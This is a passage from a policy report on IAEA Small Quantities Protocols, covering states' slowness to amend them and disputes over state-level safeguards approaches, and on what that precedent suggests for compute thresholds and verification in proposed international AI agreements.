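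Non-members might be slower to adopt the revised protocol because they cannot request technical assistance on the same terms as members. They also reimburse the agency for safeguards, so each restored inspection costs them money. Reimbursement is the strongest basis for the complaint about cost, though it applies only to non-members. Non-membership could also be a sign of something else that slows adoption, such as a foreign ministry too small to follow many international organisations.

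War and political upheaval may have delayed Yemen and Myanmar. Afghanistan, however, amended its protocol in January 2016, in the middle of a war.

The Board approved a CSA with an original-text SQP for Equatorial Guinea in June 1986. These were the lightest terms the IAEA has ever offered, yet the government had still not signed by May 2023, which is some evidence against the idea that heavy duties kept governments away. The Board has since approved a new version with the revised text.

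For most of the period, states also lost nothing by waiting. In 2018, for instance, the IAEA drew a conclusion for all 45 states with a CSA and no AP, whichever SQP they had. A minister with limited time therefore had no reason to act that year rather than the next.

Low priority, limited administrative capacity and the lack of a penalty fit the record better than principled resistance. These causes also reinforce one another, because even a capable ministry can ignore a request that carries no penalty, and an overstretched one will put it behind requests that carry one.

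### Help from the IAEA

A state can ask the IAEA for help with drafting laws, a mission to review its accounting system, or places on regional courses. Young professionals can train at the agency for ten months. The agency also offers free software for managing licences and inspections, which it designed for radiation sources but suggests for nuclear material as well.

A more recent programme, COMPASS, helps governments strengthen their accounting systems and safeguards authorities over a longer period. Its partners include the European Commission and eight EU countries. Xinhua reported that COMPASS had completed its first regular cycle by November 2026. The programme addresses the shortage of skills, but it mainly helps governments run their systems well rather than persuading them to change their protocols.

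There is little evidence that assistance led directly to amendments. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA visited Sierra Leone and took part in events that an outside partner held for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. None of these five states was among the six that amended or rescinded an original-text protocol that year. Brunei and Micronesia already had the revised text, so any help they needed was with other things. Guinea brought its CSA into force in 2026, more than 14 years after signing it, and the event may have contributed.

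Visits and courses may take years to have an effect, so a state that amended in 2025 could have received its most useful help in 2022. The agency also held consultations in Geneva, New York and Vienna. Governments that ask for help may be the ones already planning to amend, in which case assistance would come before an amendment without causing it.

The letters of September 2020 allow a slightly better comparison. Six states with a CSA in force adopted the revised text in the 32 months before the letters, and nine did in the 32 months after, from a smaller pool. A reminder seems to have helped some governments, including Sudan, which amended within six months. But Saint Lucia, one of the nine, was answering a letter from 2018. With so few cases, the rest of the increase could be chance.

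### Whether losing the safeguards conclusion made a difference

The IAEA's decision to stop drawing conclusions for states with the original text was the first real consequence of keeping it. The number of such states fell faster around that time. Five of 31 gave up the original text between September 2020 and April 2022 (16%), and seven of 22 did so between May 2023 and the end of 2024 (32%), a period only about a month longer.

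Some of that increase came from Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, which were building research reactors and needed the full agreement in any case. Without them, the later figure is five of 20, or 25%. The remaining increase of nine percentage points amounts to about two states.

The order of events does not settle the matter either. The agency publishes each year's results the following year, so those for 2024 appeared in 2025. According to the IAEA, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had already amended its protocol on 2 January 2025, in reply to the letter of September 2020, so the published results cannot have caused that decision. An earlier warning might have, because by 2022 the agency was already telling governments that it was becoming harder to draw sound conclusions for these states.

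The 13 states that still had the original text in June 2025 are a better test, because the consequence of keeping it had been published by then. A year later, some of them had not changed it. For a country with no reactor, no plans for one and no neighbour asking questions, a missing line in the IAEA's annual results may be too small a loss to bring to the foreign minister's attention.

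## Whether unequal duties are seen as fair

Few governments have refused the revised text on principle, but governments can comply with a rule they think is unfair. Safeguards treat states unequally in several ways, and governments object to some of these much more than to others.

An SQP gives a state lighter duties under a rule open to every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. The same quantity limits and facility condition apply to Kenya, which qualifies, and to Canada, which does not because it has power reactors. Officials in either country can determine whether it qualifies from their own inventory.

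The five nuclear-weapon states have lighter duties because of their status. No other country can now join them, however it behaves.

Duties can also depend on the inspectors' judgement of a country. The IAEA studies the country's technology, agreements and record of cooperation, then decides how much checking the country needs. Two countries with identical stocks of uranium may therefore receive different amounts of checking.

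The original SQP text has drifted from an open rule towards a status, since the Board closed it to newcomers in September 2005.

### Why the IAEA wanted to treat states differently

The longest argument about duties set by judgement ran from 2012 to 2014 and was over state-level approaches, the plans that set the kind and amount of verification for a whole country.

Before these plans, inspectors followed a checklist, the "safeguards criteria" that the agency wrote in the late 1980s to fix how often and how intensively to inspect each type of plant. In writing them, the agency assumed that any state might have every capability needed to make a bomb, according to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Similar plants therefore received similar inspections, whichever country they were in.

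The Carnegie Endowment's *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (2012) quotes Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards, complaining about a "one-size-fits-all approach". He said inspectors had spent much of their effort on states that showed no sign of cheating, while states that intended to deceive went undetected.

The agency began using state-level approaches in 2001, at first only for states with the broader conclusion. These states usually had fewer inspections as a result. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the agency was satisfied that the country had no hidden reprocessing plant, it could cut inspections at the reactor from four a year to one.

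Nobody seriously challenged this practice for a decade. But in 2010 the agency announced that it would extend state-level approaches, which are plans tailored to each state, to all states with CSAs, including those that had never accepted an AP or asked for a tailored plan.

Some supporters of the change had already described it in terms that critics could use against it. The *NGSI Report*, a US government report published no later than January 2009, called the old checklist "non-discriminatory" and said the new approach provided deeper analysis of particular states.

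### What governments feared

In June 2012 Russia told a closed Board meeting that the state-level approach was discriminatory. The criticism was unexpected because Russia had supported earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no CSA, so the inspections in dispute would mostly take place in other countries.

Other governments raised doubts at the General Conference that September. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland were among those that wanted more information. Iran opposed the approach outright, and Cuba and Venezuela shared Russia's concerns. Perhaps a dozen states in all were unwilling to endorse the plans.

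Argentina and Brazil, which had no Additional Protocol and did not want one, suspected that the IAEA might use a state-level approach to seek information that states must provide only under that protocol. Switzerland asked what criteria the agency would apply and how it would evaluate information. Iran wanted the agency to go back to checking only declared material.

The fear of political criteria had some basis. At an NPT meeting in April 2012, a European country suggested that the agency consider whether a state was a democracy. The suggestion was soon dropped, but Russia asked the agency for a full list of the factors it intended to use. Australia had proposed its own list, which included a state's history of accepting non-proliferation norms and its reasons for particular nuclear activities. Australia acknowledged that a few of its factors might be hard to quantify.

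Hibbs (2012) reported in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* that Russia also complained of double standards. The Board had dealt harshly with Iran for failing to report nuclear work, but in 2005 it did not find South Korea non-compliant for enriching uranium with a laser without reporting it. Some Western experts agreed with Russia on the principle, though many added that South Korea's offences were minor compared with Iran's long record of deception. The example also predates the plan to extend state-level approaches, and it concerns how the Board responds to a violation, not how inspectors plan their work.

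The most serious worry was about the agency's use of intelligence from governments. In November 2011 it had relied partly on such intelligence when it published allegations about Iranian weapons work. Russia feared that the United States and its allies, which collect far more intelligence than anyone else, could steer inspections towards their opponents. Several other governments were also wary because of the false American claims about Iraq before the 2003 war.

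Most of the people Hibbs spoke to in Vienna thought Russia's real dispute was with the West. That is plausible, because Russia objected at a time when President Putin was urging its ambassadors to defend national interests more forcefully. But Russia's questions could still be fair even if its motives were selfish. Two years later, in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, Hibbs (2014) called them good questions that the agency had to answer.

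### The IAEA's answers of 2013 and 2014

The General Conference asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain the plans to the Board. His report of August 2013, GOV/2013/38, set out how the agency would plan its work in a state with a CSA. Analysts would first list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon, a step called acquisition path analysis. They would then rank these paths, decide what inspectors had to be able to detect on each, and choose measures to detect it.

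The report gives the example of a state whose only nuclear plant is a reactor. The state could, for instance, remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. The agency could look for such a plant by taking environmental samples at research institutes and following the work of the country's scientists.

The report limited the information that could make one state's plan differ from another's to six "State-specific factors":

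- the type of safeguards agreement and the safeguards conclusion the agency has drawn;
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of its national accounting system;
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation;
- the agency's experience of applying safeguards in the state.

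The agency promised to assess these factors objectively and without political considerations, and said they were "not used to rate or grade States". The promise of objectivity is hard to reconcile with the factor on cooperation. The report defines cooperation partly by whether a state's declarations are timely, correct and complete, which inspectors can measure, but also by how far the state helps to resolve anomalies, which leaves more room for opinion.

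The Board "took note of" the report in September 2013, a formula that signals neither approval nor disapproval. Several members wanted more detail, so the Secretariat held six technical meetings with governments between January and July 2014. These meetings led to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (GOV/2014/41, 2014).

This document hardly changed the six factors but called the list "exhaustive", so the agency could not add a seventh, such as a state's form of government, without breaking that commitment. The agency also promised that state-level approaches would create no new rights or obligations and would not substitute for an Additional Protocol. It said it would consult each state about the plan for that state and did not aim to shift verification from one group of states to another.

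The document also covers states with either version of the SQP, because they have CSAs. The agency promised consistent treatment only among states "with the same type of safeguards agreement". This promise did not affect the privileges of nuclear-weapon states, which have a different type of agreement. Under that type, the agency looks only for the withdrawal of material from plants selected for safeguards.

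### How the General Conference responded

When the General Conference met in September 2014, Russia said that extensive discussions over the past year had produced little progress. It proposed amendments, most of which repeated the agency's own assurances. The table compares these proposals, recorded in the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), with the final resolution, which appears in French in the IAEA's *Renforcement de l’efficacité et amélioration de l’efficience des garanties de l’Agence* (2014).

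| Russian proposal | Resolution of September 2014 |
|---|---|
| No new rights or obligations for states or the agency | Included |
| No use of state-level approaches to obtain what only an AP provides | Included |
| Consultation with each state on its plan | Included, along with the state's agreement to practical arrangements for inspections |
| No shifting of verification from one group of states to another | Left out |
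| A new report with a clearer and exhaustive list of factors | Left out |
| The Secretariat to defend before the Board the information behind findings of undeclared activity, where a state without an AP has not cooperated | Left out |

The last proposal would have changed the most. Russia argued that it would keep unverified or slanderous information out of the agency's findings. The United States replied that it went beyond anything the Board had discussed. The proposal might also have discouraged governments from sharing intelligence, since an open debate could expose a source.

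Brazil offered its own list of assurances, and Argentina said it still had legal and technical concerns. South Africa was more satisfied and described the 2014 document as a point of reference if any inconsistency arose. On the last morning Austria presented a compromise draft that listed several assurances, and Russia said the draft still did not reflect its views, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2015). The final text went a little further, adding, for example, that the agency would use safeguards information only for the safeguards agreement in force with the state concerned.

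The resolution also says that safeguards should remain non-discriminatory and that only objective factors should determine how the agency applies them. The IAEA's 2015 resolution repeats this and excludes "political or other extraneous considerations".

Governments therefore accepted judgement only with written limits, and some remained uneasy. In 2019 Russia joined the consensus on the yearly resolution but complained that nobody had yet defined which information counted as relevant to safeguards (IAEA, *Committee of the Whole Record of the First Meeting*, 2019). Hibbs (2020) wrote that the United States and Russia had increasingly disagreed over the changes to safeguards for about a decade.

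### The method reported in 2025

The IAEA's early state-level approaches were not always consistent, and in 2019 it began a project to standardise them. Under the resulting method, which the agency described in August 2025, analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each path to a significant quantity of weapons material. They classify the paths as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).

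To keep the estimates consistent, outside experts helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times and specify the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build one. The experts came from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, so two of the governments that had questioned the approach in 2012 helped write its technical rules.

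Each path then gets a "coverage goal" for how likely the agency should be to detect an attempt to use it. Shorter paths have higher goals, especially if they involve separated plutonium, high enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. A team for each state chooses the inspections and headquarters work needed to meet the goals, within the limits of the state's agreement. Several levels of management review the team's plan.

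Suppose two countries each have one research reactor of the same design. The first also has a large chemical industry and engineers who have handled radioactive material, and analysts estimate that it could build a secret reprocessing plant and extract enough plutonium for a weapon in 18 months. The second would need six years. The first would receive more checking, although both have declared the same kind of reactor and fuel.

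By June 2025 the agency had used the method for 45 states, all with an AP and the broader conclusion. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few. These figures support the assurance that state-level approaches would not add to inspections overall. They cannot show whether effort has moved between groups of states, because the agency had not yet adapted the method for states without the broader conclusion.

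### Differentiation without discrimination

The agency says the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". It bases the coverage goals on a state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the type of safeguards conclusion the state has received.

The claim is reasonable if discrimination means treating states differently for reasons unrelated to the purpose of safeguards, which is timely detection. A short path leaves the agency less time to detect secret work. If each inspection independently has a 50% chance of noticing such work in progress, one inspection a year gives the agency a 50% chance of catching a one-year effort before it succeeds and about a 98% chance of catching a six-year effort, because it gets six attempts. Identical schedules would therefore give very unequal protection. To match the longer case, the agency would need six inspections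 in the single year.

Analysts using this method also assess what a state could do rather than its motives. A government with advanced industry and a record of full compliance may find this unfair, because it is checked more than a hostile government with less capable engineers. The method therefore only partly addresses Nackaerts' complaint about wasting effort on honest states.

Judgement enters mainly through the safeguards conclusion. The agency sets itself less demanding goals in a state with the broader conclusion, but it also decides which states receive that conclusion. If inspectors were biased against a country, they could withhold the conclusion and then apply the method to it consistently. The requirement that a state have an additional protocol is an open rule, but the conclusion also requires a finding that the state has no undeclared activity, which depends on how inspectors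 read the evidence.

States also have few ways to check that they are treated equally. The plans are internal documents, and the agency keeps safeguards information confidential. A government can discuss its own plan with the agency but cannot compare it with its neighbour's. The agency calls its results reproducible but has published no test of this, such as having two teams analyse the same country separately.

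The use of intelligence remains the approach's weakest point. The agency says most of its information comes from states' own reports and from its inspections, but the list of six factors that limits its planning does not limit whose tips it may follow up. Tariq Rauf, a former senior IAEA official, says in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026) that the use of such tips politicised the approach. Governments that provide intelligence often insist on anonymity, so the accused state may never learn what allegations it has to answer.

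Rauf also said that many governments saw Amano as close to the United States, and that the agency's standing has since improved under Rafael Grossi. If he is right, governments' trust in the method depends partly on who runs the agency.

An SQP requires much less trust of this kind. Two countries with five tonnes of natural uranium and no nuclear plants are equally entitled to one, even if one country has a far stronger chemical industry. The rule is cruder because it ignores what each country could do with the uranium, but neither government has to wonder what the inspectors think of its country.

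### What governments say about SQPs

Governments have argued much less about the fairness of SQPs than about state-level approaches. The 2014 resolution called on all states with the original text to amend or rescind it as soon as their legal and constitutional requirements allowed. This was firmer than the 2005 wording, which encouraged states to act, but no delegation objected when the committee first went through the operative paragraphs. Saudi Arabia, which still had the original text, spoke in the debate only to say that the paragraph on state-level approaches did not reflect several delegations' comments.

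When small states complain about unequal duties, they tend to complain about the nuclear-weapon states. Singapore, which had adopted the revised SQP text in 2008, joined 20 other countries in 2014 in asking that the agency be ready to verify nuclear disarmament. Saudi Arabia had earlier demanded equal treatment with other SQP states, but did not claim that states with reactors had too few duties.

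Some evidence suggests that small states find reporting difficult. Hibbs (2013) noted that Uruguay and Monaco had missed many reporting deadlines in 2012. He thought many of the states that missed deadlines did not understand their obligations, gave them low priority or lacked resources. The pattern of late reporting, which also included Denmark and Portugal, does not suggest protest, although a government that thinks a duty unfair might also report late.

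In its public proposals, the Vienna Group of Ten, which includes Canada, Finland and Sweden, objects to the original SQP text because it weakens the IAEA's ability to draw conclusions. The group's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024) urges states to replace the text for this reason and does not mention the burden on others, although states with large nuclear programmes could complain that SQP states do too little. The group's members have little to gain from equal paperwork, since an uninspected hospital in Samoa takes no business from a Canadian reactor company.

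Iran made the clearest complaint that another state's duties were too light. According to the International Crisis Group, Iran's representative told the Board that the Saudi programme was not transparent and that the Trump administration was rewarding "irresponsible behavior" by approving transfers of nuclear know-how to the kingdom. This is poor evidence that governments resent light duties for states with almost no nuclear material, because Iran was under heavy inspection and had an obvious motive to complain, and because Saudi Arabia's nuclear plans had outgrown its exemption.

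The general silence could mean that most governments find the arrangement fair, but it has other explanations. A two-person office seldom sends a speaker to Vienna. More than half of the 15 slowest states to amend were outside the IAEA in 2013, so they had no vote at the General Conference. A government that resented the revised text could also leave the agency's letter unanswered, without consequence for most of the period and without explaining itself publicly.

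Interviews could separate these explanations. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia spoke to representatives of states that had amended their protocols, but their findings mainly concern procedure. A researcher could ask officials in Fiji, Oman and Zambia, which all amended late, whether anyone in government had argued that the new duties were unfair, and whether their state would have amended sooner if its neighbours had. The same questions would reveal more in states that still have the original text. Ministry files would help to check the answers, because an official may prefer to remember a delay as a principled objection even if the cause was an administrative problem, such as a lost letter.

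## What the precedent suggests for states with little AI compute

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit or monitor AI development. Many rely on counting AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, much as safeguards rely on counting nuclear material. Most countries have very little compute, so negotiators would have to decide what to require of them, as the IAEA did for countries with little uranium or plutonium.

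The SQP has received little attention as a model for AI governance. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools but mentions the SQP only once, in a list of agreements that the paper leaves aside. Applying the SQP to chips is an inference from the nuclear record.

### Where the compute is

Only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres, and more than 150 have virtually no compute for training modern models, according to an Oxford study reported in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the number with such data centres at 33. The group with almost no compute is larger than the group of 99 states that had an SQP in operation in June 2025. Most states would therefore have light duties under an AI agreement.

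Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, maps 482 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset and places 77.6% of capacity in the United States, 10.8% in China and 11.6% in all other countries. The Tony Blair Institute puts the combined American and Chinese share above 90%. Shares by owner and by location can differ widely, because an American company may keep its chips in another country.

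These figures are least reliable for small holders. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15% of the total, and it looked for large sites. A country with a few hundred chips could easily be missing from its data.

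### The floors in current proposals

The drafts measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, and a group of chips by its speed. Their usual unit of speed is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. This unit lets inspectors add up the capacity of different kinds of chips, just as the effective kilogram lets them add up different nuclear materials.

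The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

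Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that four set numerical thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Training monitored or licensed above (operations) | Hardware monitored or licensed above |
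|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The other four proposals concentrate on methods of verification and do not set a number for the threshold. In one of them, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to reach small data centres as well as large ones. They also write that a floor exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to implement but would leave a significant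 share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first.

The MIRI floor of 16 applies to each cluster, not to a country's total, so it is more like the nuclear distinction between a facility and a location outside facilities than like an SQP. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building has 24 chips and exceeds the floor. Both the university and a company with 100,000 chips would have to accept continuous on-site verification, although the draft lets inspectors vary their methods with a cluster's sensitivity and the likelihood of its use for AI.

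### What a small holding can compute

The number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the time in seconds. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The table applies the same assumptions to larger holdings.

| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
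|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²² | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times for 16 chips, 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban, because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format in which the chips run twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, 16 chips would pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but take years to reach the ban. A laboratory with no hardware to declare could therefore start a run without the written approval that the draft requires from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and nobody outside the laboratory would know.

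The right floor depends on the ban it protects. If negotiators want any undeclared holding to need at least a year to reach the banned level, they could exempt at most about 79 chips under a ban at 10²⁴ operations, or about 79,000 under a ban at 10²⁷. Aguirre's floor of roughly 1,000 chips is much higher than MIRI's 16, but so is the ban it protects. 1,000 chips would need 79 years to reach Aguirre's ban and only 29 days to reach MIRI's.

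A limit on chips has to account for time, because chips keep computing. A kilogram of plutonium in storage remains one eighth of a significant quantity, but sixteen chips that do one twentieth of a banned run in 90 days can complete the run in five years. Limiting the number of chips slows a run without preventing it, so the limit protects an agreement only if somebody would notice a long run before it finished.

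### The SQP's five parts, applied to chips

The revised SQP sets a limit, requires a declaration and early notice, gives the IAEA a right to check, and automatically restores a state's full duties when it no longer qualifies. The MIRI draft has a rough counterpart to each of these provisions.

| Part | Revised SQP | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Total holdings in the country | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster |
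| First declaration | Initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the text takes effect | Register of clusters above the limit within 120 days, then an update at least every 90 days |
| Early notice | On the decision to build a facility | At least 14 days before any transfer of AI chips, which also needs approval |
| Right to check | Ad hoc inspection of declared material, and special inspections | Continuous verification of declared clusters, and challenge inspections of suspected sites |
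| Above the limit | All of Part II applies | All duties apply to the cluster |

A limit on a country's total would close a gap that the cluster rule leaves. Twenty separate sites with 16 chips each would have 320 chips in all, which could perform about 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, but none of the sites would appear in the register. The MIRI draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to escape the rule, or to link small groups of chips into a larger one, but inspectors could hardly enforce either prohibition without knowing where the small groups were. Under an SQP-style rule, the government would count all 320 chips and find that the country was over the limit.

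The total could also support a middle tier between no duties and continuous monitoring. With a ban at 10²⁴ operations, a state with up to about 80 chips might declare them once a year and accept an occasional visit. The university with 24 chips would then have to submit a list and spend a day of one person's time. Scher and colleagues set their floor at 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many and partly because smaller groups are hard to find. Those are good reasons to exempt private owners below that floor, but they don't determine what a whole country should report.

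The first declaration would list every AI chip in the country, or state that there were none. As a model, Krawec suggests a "hardware inventory report" that would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Companies would send it in confidence to an international body. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve soon, because no body yet has the power to demand such reports. A country with four servers could list them with little work, but deciding what to count would be harder. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a country without a data centre may still have thousands of relevant chips in gaming computers.

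Sellers' records would provide a check, as export reports do for uranium. The chip trade is easier to follow than the uranium trade in one respect, because a small state cannot produce its own H100s the way it might mine uranium. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. If the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined.

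That makes the opening inventory more urgent than it was for nuclear material. Many initial reports to the IAEA came years late. If the inventory under an AI agreement were as late, new chips would be tracked carefully while old ones changed hands unrecorded.

### How early the notice has to come

A research reactor takes years to build, which gives the IAEA time to react. But a manufacturer can deliver a small data centre holding about 100 H100-equivalents in a single 12-metre container, and 1,000 chips can exceed the compute limit in the MIRI ban in 29 days. The six months' notice in the original SQP text would be useless, since a state could give notice, install the chips and finish a banned training run before the period ended.

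The revised SQP moved the trigger earlier, to the decision to build a facility. A decision is hard to date, however, and a government may not know what a private company has decided. A signed order for chips is easier to date, and both buyer and seller have a record of it. An AI version of the SQP's facility condition could therefore end a state's light duties when anyone in the country orders enough chips to take the state over the limit. For large sites, a building permit or an electricity contract could serve as an earlier trigger. A hall with a 10-megawatt power supply but no chips is equivalent to the finished but unfuelled reactor that the original SQP exempted.

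MIRI's 14 days' notice gives later warning than an order would. Unlike the SQP, however, MIRI's proposal requires the international body to approve each transfer, so chips cannot lawfully arrive while the body is still considering the notice.

### What an inspector could find

Nuclear material gives inspectors physical evidence, such as the samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration. Chips leave no comparable residue, so an inspector who counts 24 of them still can't tell what they computed last month. The inspected party would need to keep records that an outsider could test, for example by rerunning part of a declared job and comparing the results.

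If a country has too few chips to reach the banned amount of compute within a year, inspectors would need to confirm only the number of chips, about once a year. They would not need to check how the chips are used, so owners would not have to expose research data or customers' files. A low national limit would therefore protect privacy as well as save work.

The accuracy of the count depends on finding undeclared chips. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these sites need large cooling plants that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts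 and missed all four below it. A hidden site could therefore hold more than a hundred times as many chips as an 80-chip limit allows and still escape detection by satellite.

Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity bills, informants and visits. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, which the United States and China must both approve. The host country then has 24 hours to grant access, and no country can receive more than 20 of these inspections a year. The revised SQP gives inspectors no power this strong, and the week's notice that the IAEA gives SQP states would leave time to move equipment that fits on a lorry.

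### Chips in other countries

A state can use AI chips located abroad. A government without a data centre could rent 1,000 of them for a month and pass 10²⁴ operations, while truthfully declaring that it had no chips. Capacity for this may exist, since Epoch AI reported in 2026 that a great deal of the world's compute is not used by the leading AI laboratories. Uranium has no real equivalent, because a country has to ship its fuel abroad to irradiate it in a foreign reactor.

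Renting compute abroad is less of a problem when the host state has signed the agreement, since monitors at the data centre would see the run. It remains a problem if the host is outside the agreement or has light duties itself. A small country might also host 20,000 chips for a foreign company. If chips are counted by location, that country is a large holder, even if its own citizens use none of them.

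One response is to count compute by who uses it, which American export rules already partly do. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the US government confirmed in May 2026 guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips will be. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires certain licence applicants to list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer must also check its customers to keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

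These rules show that a government can ask who is using a chip as well as where it is. But they are a poor model in another way, because one country wrote them and they sort users by nationality. An agreement that copied them would replace a rule open to anyone who qualifies with a privilege based on nationality. A neutral version would require every provider to identify its large customers and report how much compute each one used. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues both include customer checks by providers. A customer could still divide a job among several providers or hide behind shell companies, so someone would have to add up the compute reported by different providers.

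The NPT covers nuclear material under a state's control abroad as well as material on its territory, which suggests a way to divide duties between the country with the data centre and the customer's country. By analogy, the host country would account for the number of chips and give inspectors access to them, and the customer's country would account for what the customer trained. A small host would then have full duties for the data centre but would not have to explain a foreign company's research.

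### Limits that grow looser

The compute needed for an AI model of a given ability falls each year, while a significant quantity of plutonium stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that developers need about a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach the same level. At that rate, five years from now 16 chips could do what takes 3,900 today.

The limit could be revised on a schedule, but that would soon stop working. To keep the same level of protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one before the end of the third. A limit of 80 would last four years. After that, the agreement would have to cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would in any case be wrong. They propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, which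 is a far heavier demand than any in a safeguards agreement. If a government rejects such restrictions, light duties based on a chip count will work for only a few years.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A yearly schedule would have missed this change, so their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council approves it.

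The SQP shows how slow revision can be without such a power, since half the protocols on the IAEA's list took nearly 13 years to change. If compute needs fell threefold a year for 13 years, an unrevised limit would be about 1.6 million times too loose. The trend can't be expected to hold for that long, but at that rate even a two-year delay would make the limit nine times too loose.

Negotiators could write the schedule for lowering the limit into the original agreement, so that a state would consent once, when it signed, rather than each time the limit fell. They could also give each exemption an end date, which the Board did not do in 2005. A state would then have to renew its declaration every two years or take on full duties.

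### Pooling small allowances

Allowances that are harmless individually can be dangerous when combined. If 150 states pooled 16 exempt chips each, the 2,400 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Eight states with a kilogram of plutonium each could also pool it to make a significant quantity, but they would have to move it across borders. Chips can work together over a network without being moved, if Harack and colleagues are right about distributed training.

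150 governments would struggle to keep such a project secret. It is more plausible that one company would rent or own a few chips in each of 20 countries. The MIRI definition partly covers this case because it treats chips as one cluster if they work together on the same job, wherever they are. Enforcing it depends on finding the connection between the chips, through network traffic or through the owner. Reports broken down by user would also help, because the same customer's name would appear in several countries' reports.

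Neighbouring states with little money may have good reason to share a research centre, and a rule that counted its chips against each state's limit would discourage them from doing so. They could instead declare the centre jointly and accept full duties for that site, while their other chips stayed under the national limits. Regions may also want a common minimum set of safeguards. In the Middle East, talks on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction have covered which safeguards every member should accept. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* argues that those talks, together with growing interest in nuclear energy, justify a new look at the limitations of the SQP there.

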